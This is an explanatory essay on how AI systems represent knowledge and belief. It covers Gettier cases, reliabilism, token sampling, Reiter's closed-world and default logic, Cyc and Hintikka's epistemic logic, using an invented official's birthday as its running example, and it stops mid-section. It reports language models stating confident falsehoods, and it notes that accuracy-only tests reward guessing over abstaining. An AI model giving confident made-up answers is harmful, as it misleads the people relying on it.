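# How AI systems represent knowledge and belief, and why language models state falsehoods with confidence

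## What it means for a machine to know, believe or have a reason

Researchers have built or modelled the way an AI system holds information about the world in several forms: as explicit sentences from which a program draws conclusions, as truth across all the ways the world might be, as conclusions stored with the reasons for them, and as probabilities. In language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the information is held in billions of numbers adjusted by training rather than written in by hand. Each approach implies a different account of what it means for a machine to know something, and therefore of what has gone wrong when it makes a mistake. Language models have made the question pressing because they produce false statements in the same fluent, confident prose as true ones.

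Someone asks an AI system for the birthday of Mara Lind, a minor official invented for this example. Nobody ever gave the system the date, but it answers "March 12".

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available language model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

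### Truth, belief and knowledge

A proposition is the content of a statement, and it is either true or false. "Mara Lind's birthday is March 12" and "Mara Lind has her birthday on the twelfth of March" express the same proposition. Its truth depends only on when she was born, not on whether anyone can find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a coin that someone flips and never checks. It may be true that the coin landed heads even if nobody can ever tell.

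To believe a proposition is, roughly, to take it to be the case. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, the belief is true if and only if the world is the way the believer takes it to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief notes that adults believe a vast number of things but have only a few of them in mind at any time, so believing something does not require thinking about it. A belief is therefore a state, and a printed sentence is at best evidence of one. Whether language models have such states is disputed, and a program could output "March 12" without taking anything to be the case.

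On the best-known analysis, a subject knows a proposition if and only if the proposition is true, the subject believes it, and the subject is justified in believing it. People often call this the traditional analysis, though the Stanford entry describes its wide acceptance as something of a convenient fiction, and it was spelled out mainly by its critics. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. A blind guess at a birthday has about one chance in 365 of being right. If the system guesses that Mara Lind's birthday is March 12 and is right, its answer is true, but it still did not know the date.

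Some philosophers also dispute the belief condition. Colin Radford described Albert, who takes a history quiz convinced that he knows none of the answers. He gives the right year for the death of Queen Elizabeth I, 1603, and gets most of the other questions right as well. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date, since he evidently learned it once and never forgot it, but does not believe it, since he thinks he is guessing. Other philosophers deny that Albert knows the date, or hold that he does believe it. Whichever view is right, having learned a fact and being confident of it do not always go together, either in people or in a machine's outputs.

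*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) uses two cases to show that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it. His conclusion is true and he has good grounds for it, but he is right by accident, so he does not know it.

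The same accident can happen to a machine. Suppose a system looks up Mara Lind's birthday in a staff directory that is nearly always correct. A clerk has typed another official's birthday into her entry by mistake, but the two women happen to share it. The system answers March 12, which is true and comes from a good source, but is again right only by luck.

Philosophers have proposed many further conditions to close this gap, but none of the resulting analyses has won wide acceptance. Robert Nozick defended one condition that fits the guessing machine well. It requires that S would not have believed P if P had been false. If Mara Lind's birthday had been March 13, the system that was never told it would still have answered March 12, so its answer fails the test. Most epistemologists now reject this condition as a general requirement on knowledge. It implies, implausibly, that a man can know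 that he has hands without knowing that he isn't a handless victim of a deceiving demon.

### Reasons and reliable processes

*What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979) sets aside the natural view that a belief is justified when the believer can say why she holds it. On that view, a justification is an argument or a set of reasons that the believer could give if asked.

Goldman's objection relies on cases like forgotten evidence. A person learns something on excellent grounds, and years later remembers the fact but not the grounds. She can't defend the belief, yet it seems wrong to say it is no longer justified. Goldman proposed that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced or sustains it, a view now called reliabilism. Perception, memory and good reasoning justify beliefs because they mostly yield true ones, unlike wishful thinking and guesswork. The process need not be perfect,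 so a justified belief can be false. The believer also doesn't need to know that the process is reliable.

Goldman refines the account for processes that start from other beliefs, such as memory and reasoning. These can't be expected to produce true beliefs from false ones, so they need only be conditionally reliable, meaning that their outputs are mostly true when their inputs are true. The output is then justified only if the inputs are justified too.

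The two views differ over language models. A model might answer a whole class of questions correctly nearly every time without having reasons for any of its answers, and on the reliabilist view that would not be a defect. A model can also write a persuasive paragraph in support of March 12. Someone who holds the reasons view should not accept that paragraph too quickly, because it matters whether the belief rests on the reasons. The Stanford entry on knowledge gives the example of Ingrid, who has excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous but ignores it, and comes to believe the place is dangerous because a black cat crossed the street. She has good reasons, but her belief does not rest on them. The same may be true of a model that composes its reasons after it has answered.

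Reliabilism has its own difficulty, which Goldman already saw and which Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, counts among the main challenges to the view. The process that produces a belief can be described broadly or narrowly, and its reliability varies with the description. For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, observe that language models rarely go wrong on the capitals of countries, which training text repeats often, but make many errors on birthdays and other one-off details. The process behind an answer could be described as "answering questions", "answering questions about capitals" or "answering questions about the birthdays of minor officials". The computation is of the same general kind in each case, but its reliability differs greatly between the three descriptions.

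Beddor tentatively prefers a hybrid of reliabilism and its main rival, evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified if the believer's total evidence supports it. How one judges much of what follows about machines depends on which of the two theories one emphasizes.

### How a language model produces a sentence

A language model is a neural network, which is made up of many simple arithmetical units. The connections between them carry adjustable numbers called weights. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes how such a network generates text.

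The program first cuts the input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and converts each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers, and each layer adjusts the numbers for a token in the light of the tokens around it. The numbers that the network computes along the way are its internal states. At the end it produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If token *k* has the score *x<sub>k</sub>*, its probability is

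$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

where *T* is a setting called temperature, which the user can often choose. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the", and for simplicity only three tokens are in play: "mat" with a score of 2, "chair" with 1 and "train" with 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.5 they are about 87%, 12% and 2%. Lower temperatures favour the leading token, and close to zero it takes practically everything.

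The program then picks one token by a weighted random choice, a step called sampling, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again. In Keeling and Street's example, the question "Who directed Fight Club?" might yield "David", and the question followed by "David" might then yield "Fincher". The program can produce an answer of any length by repeating these steps.

Training sets the weights in two stages. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token in a body of text, often trillions of words long, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each error to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model continues text plausibly but converses poorly. Post-training then adjusts the weights further, typically using example conversations and human rankings of alternative answers, so that the model follows instructions and tends to give helpful and honest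 replies.

None of these steps looks up facts outside the weights or checks the finished sentence against the world. The phrase "Mara Lind's birthday is" makes dates probable because dates follow such phrases in the training text. "I don't know" is also a possible continuation, though a test that gives no credit for abstaining favours giving a date. If developers attach a tool such as web search, the tool adds retrieved text to the model's input. That text may well contain the right date, and the model generates its answer from it by the same token-by-token procedure.

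Language models are trained to predict tokens, but it doesn't follow that they "only" predict tokens and cannot know or reason. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this inference the redescription fallacy. It overlooks post-training, which optimizes models for things other than prediction, and it confuses the task that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Predicting text well might require a network to build up something like a store of facts. A description of the training procedure doesn't settle whether trained models have done so.

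### Hallucination, and three ways to be confident

A plausible but false or unsupported statement by a language model is usually called a hallucination. The word is unfortunate, since such statements don't resemble a disturbance of perception, and its definitions differ. Kalai and colleagues use it in their 2026 paper for confident, plausible falsehoods. Another common definition, mentioned in their 2025 paper, covers any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. If March 12 happens to be Mara Lind's birthday, a model's lucky guess of that date is a hallucination under the second definition but not the first.

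"Confident" also has more than one meaning. It can mean that the answer is worded without hedging, that the model assigns the answer a high probability, or that the model gives the same answer every time it is asked. A single answer can be confident in one of these senses but not in another.

Suppose the model answers the question about Mara Lind with only "March 12", which expresses no doubt. It gave "March" a probability of 20%, more than any other month, and then gave "12" the same probability, more than any other day. The whole answer therefore had a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. In a hundred runs at a temperature of 1, the model would give this answer about four times. At a temperature close to zero, it would do so every time, even though its weights are the same, because the program would pick the most probable token at each step.

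Keeling and Street raise this dependence on temperature as an objection to measuring a model's degree of belief by the consistency of its answers. They think sampling from the full range of tokens at a temperature of 1 would remove the distortion, but they still see no positive reason to think that consistency tracks belief. Using the model's probabilities raises a different problem, because the model assigns them to strings of tokens, whereas beliefs are about propositions. The probability of a single date is therefore split among "March 12", "12 March" and "the twelfth of March". Rewording the question can also change the probability. One can also ask the model how sure it is, but an answer of "90%" is more generated text. Even if such figures were well calibrated, meaning that claims given 90% confidence turned out true 90% of the time, a model might achieve this by imitating a well-calibrated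 person.

### Where confident falsehoods come from

Answers that read alike can have quite different origins. In the Mara Lind case, the training text had no date for her, and the model guessed one. The same thing seems to have happened in an example from the 2026 paper. When asked what "PGGB" stands for, three popular chatbots gave three different wrong expansions, one of them an investment fund.

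If a web page in the training text had wrongly given Mara Lind's birthday as March 12, the model would instead be repeating a false source. Such errors occur, but Kalai and colleagues argue that they can't be the whole explanation, because pretraining would lead to falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text were true. Goldman's refinement fits this case well, because the model would have passed on what it received, as a good memory would, and the fault would be in the input. Supposing that the model has beliefs, a reliabilist could call this one justified though false if the page belonged to a source that is nearly always right, but nobody would say that of the guess.

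The remaining possibility is that the model has the information and misreports it. For example, the training text might give the correct date many times, and the model might produce that date for one wording of the question but a wrong date for another. Good real examples are harder to find. The closest in the 2025 paper is the question of how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The answer is one, and the word is in the prompt. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and two other models did about as badly, with answers as high as 7. Kalai and colleagues call errors that contradict the prompt intrinsic hallucinations, and those that contradict the training data or outside reality extrinsic hallucinations. But it is debatable whether the model "had" the count in any useful sense, since it receives tokens rather than letters.

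The sentence "Mara Lind's birthday is March 12" is the same in all three situations. Telling them apart requires evidence other than the answer, such as the contents of the training text or the model's internal states as it produces the date.

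## Knowledge as stored sentences and what follows from them

Such evidence is easy to get from a program that stores its information as explicit sentences, because anyone can read the sentences and see which ones produced "March 12". Researchers have worked on programs of this kind since the late 1950s, and the view that an intelligent machine should work this way is often called logicism.

### The argument for a store of sentences

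John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, set out the plan in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). His proposed program, the advice taker, would search for a course of action it could prove would reach its goal, then carry it out.

Ten years later, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) gave the argument behind the plan in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that a program that acts intelligently in the world has to interpret its inputs in terms of some general representation of the world. Whoever designs the representation must decide what kinds of thing exist, what counts as information about them and how the program can get it. Even the designer of a narrow program has to make these decisions. McCarthy (1996) later observed in *What has AI in Common with Philosophy?* that such a designer does the philosophy in advance and builds a restricted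 representation into the program. McCarthy and Hayes also concluded that philosophers should reject a theory of knowledge as too vague if nobody could, even in principle, build a knowledge-seeking program on it.

They called manipulating facts the best bet for intelligence, but didn't claim to have shown that intelligence must work this way. They conceded that people may only think they use facts, and that something might behave intelligently without this kind of organization. They also allowed that simulated natural selection might one day produce an intelligent program that its designers did not understand, though they thought the method dangerous. A language model is closer to this case than to the advice taker, since its representation of the world is produced by training, not written by hand. The argument that a designer must commit to a view of knowledge is therefore much weaker for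 language models.

McCarthy and Hayes also distinguished three ways in which a representation can be adequate. It is metaphysically adequate if the world could have that form without contradicting the facts of interest. A description of the world as particles with forces between them is metaphysically adequate, but nobody could use it to record that John is at home, because nobody knows where all the particles are. A representation is epistemologically adequate if a person or machine can use it in practice to express the facts they actually have. English is epistemologically adequate for the facts people tell each other, but not for what they know about recognizing a particular face. A representation is heuristically adequate if it can express the reasoning someone actually uses to solve a problem.

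McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, divided AI along similar lines. The epistemological part studies which facts an observer can obtain, how a computer can represent them, and which conclusions they permit. The heuristic part studies how to find those conclusions in a reasonable time. A faster program may find Mara Lind's birthday if it follows from the stored sentences by a long chain of steps, but if it doesn't follow from them, even a faster program needs information from somewhere else.

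Brian Cantwell Smith stated the assumption behind this work in his 1982 dissertation, and *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis* (Rapaport, 2004) reproduces the passage. Smith's hypothesis is that any intelligent machine will contain structures that outside observers naturally read as statements of what it knows, and that these structures will help cause the behaviour that shows the knowledge. The process that operates on them responds only to their form, not their meaning. The structures must be both readable and involved in causing behaviour. If a programmer writes Mara Lind's birthday in a source code comment, an observer can read it, but the computer ignores comments, so the comment plays no part in any answer. A language model's weights do cause its answers, but nobody can simply read them as sentences.

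Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, separated knowledge from the sentences used to represent it. Engineers already described computers at several levels, from circuits up to programs, and Newell proposed another level above programs. A description at this level includes only what a system knows, what its goals are and what it can do. It predicts behaviour by a "principle of rationality": if the system knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. Sentences in logic belong to the level below and are one of many ways to represent the same knowledge.

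One of Newell's examples is the question "If you know that 2 + 2 = 4, why did you write 5?" A description in terms of knowledge and goals predicts 4. If the system answers 5, it may not have known the sum, it may have had a goal other than answering correctly, or something may have gone wrong at a lower level. Newell regarded the knowledge level as an approximation that leaves some of a system's behaviour unexplained. But it lets us say that a system knows something without first finding a sentence inside it. McCarthy, who was prepared to ascribe beliefs even to thermostats, did not require one either.

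### Yes, no and unknown

Suppose a program has the following knowledge base, with each sentence in English and, where it is short, in logical notation.

1. Mara Lind is a harbour inspector. Inspector(lind)
2. Every harbour inspector is a city official. ∀x (Inspector(x) → Official(x))
3. No city official is a judge. ∀x (Official(x) → ¬Judge(x))
4. Nobody has more than one birthday.

Suppose someone asks whether Mara Lind is a city official. The program puts her name in place of *x* in sentence 2, which gives "if Mara Lind is a harbour inspector, then she is a city official". The "if" part is sentence 1, so the program concludes that she is an official and answers yes. It can combine this conclusion with sentence 3 to derive that she is not a judge, so it answers no if asked whether she is one.

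The program can derive neither that her birthday is March 12 nor that it isn't, because all four sentences could be true whether she was born on March 12 or May 3. A statement follows from a set of sentences only if it is true in every situation where they are all true, so the right answer is "unknown". If a clerk then adds that her birthday is May 3, sentence 4 rules out March 12 and the answer changes to "no".

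A program like this can answer without guessing. Deduction never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, which makes it an ideal case of what Goldman called a conditionally reliable process. If the program reports only what it has deduced, and its code has no bugs, it can give a wrong birthday only if some stored sentence is false. An inspector can then trace the error to that sentence. (Researchers in this tradition call the stored sentences "knowledge" even when some are false.) Contradictions are a worse problem. If one clerk enters March 12 and another enters May 3, the two entries and sentence 4 together form a contradiction, and in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction, including that Mara Lind is a judge.

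The answer "unknown" is also harder to justify than the example suggests, because failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists. Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist who worked on reasoning with incomplete information, made this point in *On Reasoning by Default* (1978). For a theory as rich as arithmetic, no procedure can establish in every case that a statement doesn't follow, so the program may only be able to report that it has found no proof so far.

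### Treating what is missing as false

A traveller who looks in an airline's schedule for a direct flight from Vancouver to New York, and doesn't find one, concludes that there isn't one. The schedule doesn't say so, as it lists only the flights that exist. The traveller is making what Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, called the closed-world assumption: if the program can't derive a simple positive statement, it takes the statement to be false. If *DB* is the set of stored sentences and *P(c)* is any such statement, the program in effect reasons from

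$$DB \cup \{\neg P(c) : DB \nvdash P(c)\}$$

that is, from the stored sentences together with the denial of every simple statement that they don't imply.

Reiter's example is a small school with four teachers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and three students. A table lists four of the twelve possible teacher-student pairings, and in it *a* and *b* teach student B. A program that relies on deduction alone can't name anyone who does not teach B, because the table contains no negative facts. Under the closed-world assumption, it names *c* and *d*, as most people would. Without the assumption, someone would have to enter the other eight pairings as negative facts, and in a realistic database the negative facts vastly outnumber the positive ones.

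With this assumption, the program can no longer report that an answer is unknown. Reiter warned that it presumes complete knowledge of the subject. If the people who compiled the schedule left out a direct flight to Chicago because they didn't know whether one existed, the program would report that there wasn't one.

If a user asks this program whether Mara Lind's birthday is March 12, it answers no, because no date for her follows from the base. It also answers no for each of the other 365 possible days, counting February 29. One of these 366 denials is false, and the program states it as confidently as the rest. The error comes from treating the absence of a record as evidence that a date is wrong, not from inventing a date.

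Together, the denials imply that she has no birthday. If the base also contained the sentence "Mara Lind's birthday falls on one of the 366 days of the calendar", they would contradict it. Reiter gives the simplest case, a base whose only sentence is "*P(a)* or *P(b)*". Neither half is derivable, so the assumption adds a denial of each. He proved that a consistent base stays consistent under the assumption if it contains only Horn clauses, which are, roughly, plain facts, rules with a single conclusion such as sentence 2, and purely negative statements. But consistency doesn't make the answers true. Such a base avoids the contradiction over Mara Lind only because it can't contain the sentence about the 366 days, which offers more than one positive alternative.

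Reiter thought the assumption was justified in most applications. It suits a flight schedule, because the airline decides which flights exist and lists them all. It doesn't suit the whole of a staff directory with gaps, but the designer could apply it to job titles, if that list is complete, and treat missing birthdays as unknown.

### Rules with exceptions

Much of what people know about the world is true only in general. If a designer stores the sentences "all birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly", the knowledge base becomes contradictory as soon as it records that a particular animal is a penguin. The designer could write the exceptions into the rule, so that all birds fly except penguins, ostriches and every other flightless kind. But then the program would have to prove that a bird called Tweety is none of these before it could conclude that Tweety flies, and it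 can't do that if the base records only that Tweety is a bird.

Reiter's solution was a new kind of rule, which he developed into a full system in *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979). The rule for birds looks like this:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Bird}(x) : \mathrm{Fly}(x)}{\mathrm{Fly}(x)}$$

The rule means that if *x* is a bird, and nothing the program holds rules out that *x* flies, the program may conclude that *x* flies. *Reiter's logic for default reasoning*, a short summary of the system, calls the part after the colon the "justification". The word is misleading here, because this part gives no reason to think that Tweety flies and only requires that nothing the program holds rules it out.

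If Tweety is a penguin and nobody has told the program, it will state that Tweety flies. The program is working correctly, but its rule, though sensible, doesn't fit this bird. When someone adds that Tweety is a penguin, the rule no longer applies and the program loses its grounds for the conclusion. In ordinary deduction, adding a premise can't make an earlier conclusion stop following. Logicians call that property monotonicity, and default reasoning lacks it. Reiter therefore held that default conclusions are best viewed as beliefs, which later observations may overturn. To withdraw such a belief cleanly, a program must also find everything else it inferred from that belief, which requires a record of reasons.

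Default rules can also supply a birthday for Mara Lind. Reiter describes a travel system that assumes a person's home town is Palo Alto unless it can work out otherwise. A designer who wanted a date in every staff record could write a similar rule that gives each official the birthday January 1. Nothing in the knowledge base contradicts that date for Mara Lind, so the program answers "January 1", in the same words it would use for a date from her birth certificate. The program can keep track of which rule it used, so it could label the answer as a default, but only if the designer programs it to.

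The rule about birds and the rule about birthdays have the same logical form, although the first is usually right and the second nearly always wrong. Default logic doesn't represent how often a rule holds, which is what a reliabilist would want to know. The order in which a program applies its rules can also affect what it concludes. Suppose one rule says to conclude *B* if *A* isn't provable, and another says to conclude *A* if *B* isn't provable. Reiter wrote in 1978 that the program will reach whichever conclusion it tries first, and he called such behaviour clearly unacceptable.

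### The cost of common sense

Programs that reason from stored sentences tend to be brittle, meaning they perform well on the cases their designers had in mind and fail abruptly on others. McCarthy's example was MYCIN, a medical program that recommended treatments for bacterial infections but had no concept of processes taking place in time. Such a program need not indicate when a case is beyond its competence, so a bad recommendation can look exactly like a good one. McCarthy proposed keeping the stored sentences and adding the missing common sense.

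In 1984 Doug Lenat began Cyc, a project to do this on a very large scale by writing down the everyday knowledge that people take for granted. For example, a person has to be awake to eat, and cutting a lump of peanut butter in half gives two lumps of peanut butter, but cutting a table in half doesn't give two tables (Lenat, 1995). Textbooks and encyclopedias rarely state such things because their authors assume that readers know them, so Lenat's team had to write them in by hand.

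In 1986 Lenat estimated that the work would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. By his death in 2023, according to the obituary *Douglas B. Lenat*, he and his collaborators had spent more than 2,000 person-years and written more than 25 million rules. The labour spent was close to his higher estimate, but the number of rules was at least fifty times what he had predicted, and the system still wasn't finished in the sense he intended. He had expected Cyc to learn by reading and running its own experiments once its knowledge base was large enough, but the breakthrough he repeatedly predicted never came. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the developers considered the technology ready for use, 31 years into the project.

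Wolfram, who never managed to use Cyc himself, called it a magnificent experiment in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), and thought it had shown the need for frameworks beyond logic alone. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus didn't expect Cyc to replace language models, but argued that Lenat's goal of getting machines to represent and reason about common sense still had to be met. One project can't show that a store of sentences is unable to meet that goal. But language models now answer many questions about tables and peanut butter correctly without anyone having written rules for them, which is strong evidence that hand-written rules are not the only way to get such answers. Unlike Cyc, language models don't keep an explicit record of the sentences behind an answer.

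### The frame problem

Even a complete description of the world today doesn't specify what will still be true tomorrow. McCarthy and Hayes used the name "frame problem" for the difficulty of expressing what an event leaves unchanged. Painting a box changes its colour but doesn't move it or anything else. People hardly notice that they know this, but a program that relies on deduction needs a sentence for it, called a frame axiom. It needs more frame axioms for the fact that objects stay where they are when someone switches on a light, when it thunders and when somebody speaks. With 100 kinds of event and 100 properties that things can have, a designer might need nearly 10,000 frame axioms.

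A related difficulty is specifying when an action will work, which McCarthy called the qualification problem. A rowing boat will take people across a river unless it leaks, or has no oars, or something happens that nobody has thought of. No finite list of exceptions seems sufficient. McCarthy proposed a method he called circumscription, in which the program conjectures that there are no relevant things beyond those it has information about, and so nothing else prevents the crossing. He accepted that such conjectures could be false, and thought that people also reason this way and make some of the same errors.

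The standard reply to the frame problem also uses defaults. Reiter describes a rule that Erik Sandewall proposed in 1972, on which every event leaves everything as it was unless the program can derive otherwise. The designer no longer needs thousands of frame axioms, but the program now assumes that it can derive any change that occurs. Suppose a clerk correctly records that Mara Lind is a harbour inspector, and she later retires without anyone recording it. The program will go on stating that she is a harbour inspector. The rule is still right about most jobs on most days, and without some such rule the program would have to answer "unknown" to almost every question about the present.

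## Logics of what an agent knows, believes and does not know

Epistemic logic uses formulas to describe what an agent knows or believes. The agent can be a person, a program or one computer in a network. These formulas can also express ignorance, as in "I don't know Mara Lind's birthday". A program that answers "unknown" when it finds no proof has no such sentence, so it can't draw conclusions from its own ignorance. The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka laid the foundations of epistemic logic in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), extending earlier work by Georg Henrik von Wright.

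### Knowledge as truth in every remaining possibility

Hintikka's starting point is that information rules possibilities out. Take every way the world could be that is compatible with an agent's information, and call each one a possible world. The agent knows a proposition if it is true in all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the standard definition:

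$$w \models K\varphi \quad\text{if and only if}\quad w' \models \varphi \ \text{ for every } w' \text{ such that } wRw'$$

*Kφ* means "the agent knows that φ", *w* ⊨ *φ* means that φ is true in world *w*, and *wRw′* means that an agent in *w* can't rule out being in *w′*. Logicians usually draw *R* as arrows from world to world.

Suppose a system has reliable information that Mara Lind was born on March 12, March 30 or May 3. Call these worlds *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and *w*<sub>3</sub>. The system also has a damaged record that shows only the month. Her birthday is March 30, so *w*<sub>2</sub> is the actual world. The record rules out May but doesn't distinguish between the two March dates, so arrows run both ways between *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>. Each world also has an arrow to itself.

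The arrows from *w*<sub>2</sub> therefore lead to *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>. "Her birthday is in March" is true in both worlds, so the system knows it. Let *p* be "her birthday is March 12". Since *p* is true in *w*<sub>1</sub> and false in *w*<sub>2</sub>, the system knows neither *p* nor its denial. The arrows from *w*<sub>1</sub> lead to the same two worlds, so ¬*Kp* is true in both. This means the system knows that it doesn't know *p* (*K*¬*Kp*), and it has what it needs to answer "some day in March, but I don't know which".

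In the original case, nobody ever told the system a date. Let *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>366</sub> stand for the propositions that her birthday falls on each day of the calendar. The situation is then

$$K(d_1 \vee d_2 \vee \dots \vee d_{366}) \;\wedge\; \neg Kd_1 \wedge \neg Kd_2 \wedge \dots \wedge \neg Kd_{366}$$

The system knows that she has a birthday but does not know which day it is. The formula expressing this is consistent, whereas a program using the closed-world assumption would infer from the same missing record, for each of the 366 possible dates, that it is not her birthday.

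### The axioms

Logicians can choose how an agent's knowledge behaves by adopting axioms, and each axiom except the weakest corresponds to a condition on the arrows. The axioms' names are historical, and the letter K is both the name of an axiom and the symbol for "knows".

| Axiom | Formula | In words | Condition on the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) | An agent that knows "if φ then ψ", and knows φ, also knows ψ | None |
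| T | Kφ → φ | What an agent knows is true | Every world has an arrow to itself |
| D | Kφ → ¬K¬φ | An agent never knows both a statement and its denial | Every world has an arrow to at least one world |
| 4 | Kφ → KKφ | An agent that knows something knows that it knows it | Wherever two arrows in a row lead, a single arrow leads too |
| 5 | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | An agent that doesn't know something knows that it doesn't | If arrows lead from one world to two others, arrows also join those two |

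The same formulas can describe belief, with *B* in place of *K* and a separate set of arrows. Almost everyone accepts T for knowledge, but nobody should accept it for belief, and Hintikka treated this as the defining difference between the two. In the example, if the belief arrow from *w*<sub>2</sub> leads only to *w*<sub>1</sub>, the system falsely believes that Mara Lind's birthday is March 12, because the actual world isn't among the worlds its beliefs allow. Logicians usually keep D for belief, so beliefs can be false but can't contradict each other.

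The arrows can also represent a lucky guess. If the actual world were *w*<sub>1</sub> and its belief arrow led back to *w*<sub>1</sub>, the belief would be true, but the system still wouldn't know the date because its information wouldn't rule out March 30.

### The axiom that a confident guesser breaks

Someone who says "March 12" without hedging normally implies that they know the date. If the system has beliefs and its tone reflects them, then it believes both *p* and that it knows *p*. The second belief is written *BKp*.

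An agent that satisfies axiom 5 can believe that it knows *p* only if it does know *p*. If it doesn't know *p*, then by axiom 5 it knows that it doesn't. Since an agent believes whatever it knows, it also believes that it doesn't know *p*. This contradicts its belief that it does know *p*, and D forbids contradictory beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this result, *BKφ* → *Kφ*, to Voorbraak (1993). A confidently wrong system must therefore violate one of the assumptions, and axiom 5 is the obvious candidate.

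Removing one arrow from the example produces such a system. Suppose that if Mara Lind had been born on March 12, the system would have found that date in a reliable register. In *w*<sub>1</sub> the system could then rule out March 30, so we remove the arrow from *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>2</sub>. The arrow from *w*<sub>2</sub> to *w*<sub>1</sub> stays, because in *w*<sub>2</sub> there is no register entry and the system doesn't notice that it is missing. In *w*<sub>2</sub> the system now believes *p* and believes that it knows *p*, but it doesn't know *p*, and it doesn't know that it doesn't know *p*. T and 4 still hold.

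Hintikka rejected axiom 5 on similar grounds. An agent with little information must allow for worlds in which it has learned more, but in those worlds it can rule out being as ignorant as it was. The axiom suits computer science and game theory better, where theorists often assume agents that reason perfectly about their own information. It is far too strong as a description of people, but works better as a specification for a question-answering system, which should detect that it lacks a date before it prints one.

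Perfect access to its own beliefs wouldn't be enough for a system to detect that one of them is unsupported. The belief version of axiom 5 implies only that if an agent doesn't believe something, it believes that it doesn't. A system convinced that the answer is March 12 can satisfy that version completely, even if it has no support for the belief.

### Logical omniscience

Under this definition of knowledge, an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, because a proposition that follows from others is true in every world where they are all true. It therefore knows every logical truth. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. For example, anyone who knows the value of a 600-digit number would also know its prime factors, although much of modern cryptography relies on nobody being able to factor numbers of that size.

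This makes the model unrealistic for machines as well as people, because it can represent ignorance that comes from missing information, but not the ignorance of an agent that has the information and hasn't worked out the answer. DeepSeek-V3's miscounting of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" may be an example of the second kind. If DeepSeek-V3 knew the spelling, the logic implies that it also knew the count.

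Hintikka saw the discrepancy in 1962 and at first proposed changing the terminology. He suggested calling a person's denial of a distant consequence of what she knows "indefensible" rather than inconsistent. Few philosophers found that satisfying. He later allowed "impossible possible worlds", which contain contradictions that an agent with limited resources has failed to notice. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that two of Hintikka's responses fail. He also argues that a third response, by Max Cresswell, can be repaired only by treating knowledge as a relation to sentences, which defenders of possible worlds often wanted to avoid.

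Hector Levesque's *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984) separates explicit belief, which is what an agent actively holds true, from implicit belief, which includes everything that follows from it. Explicit belief depends on "situations", which unlike possible worlds can leave a sentence without a truth value or make it both true and false. Suppose a program explicitly believes that Mara Lind is an inspector, and that either she isn't an inspector or she is an official. In a situation where "she is an inspector" is both true and false, both beliefs are true even if "she is an official" is not. The program therefore need not explicitly believe that she is an official, but it believes this implicitly because it is true in every possible world that fits its explicit beliefs.

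This weakens omniscience but doesn't remove it, since explicit beliefs still obey a weaker logic perfectly. It also explains missed conclusions by the strange assumption that people allow that a sentence might be both true and false, when they usually miss a conclusion because they haven't thought of it.

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's proposal, in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1988), is closer to that ordinary explanation. They add a set of sentences of which the agent is aware, and define explicit belief as implicit belief plus awareness:

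$$X\varphi \;\leftrightarrow\; (B\varphi \wedge A\varphi)$$

A designer could count a program as aware of exactly the sentences whose truth it can work out within one second. Because the designer chooses which sentences to include, this method can represent almost any gap in an agent's reasoning, but it explains very little until someone gives an independent account of which sentences belong.

### Drawing conclusions from one's own ignorance

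An agent that can tell it lacks a belief can use that fact as a premise. Robert Moore, an AI researcher, developed a logic for this in *Semantical Considerations on Nonmonotonic Logic* (1985). His example is how he knows that he has no older brother. He can conclude this without having been told, because he would know about an older brother if he had one, and he knows of none. With *L* for "I believe" and *b* for "I have an older brother", the premises are *b* → *Lb* and ¬*Lb*, and ¬*b* follows by ordinary deduction.

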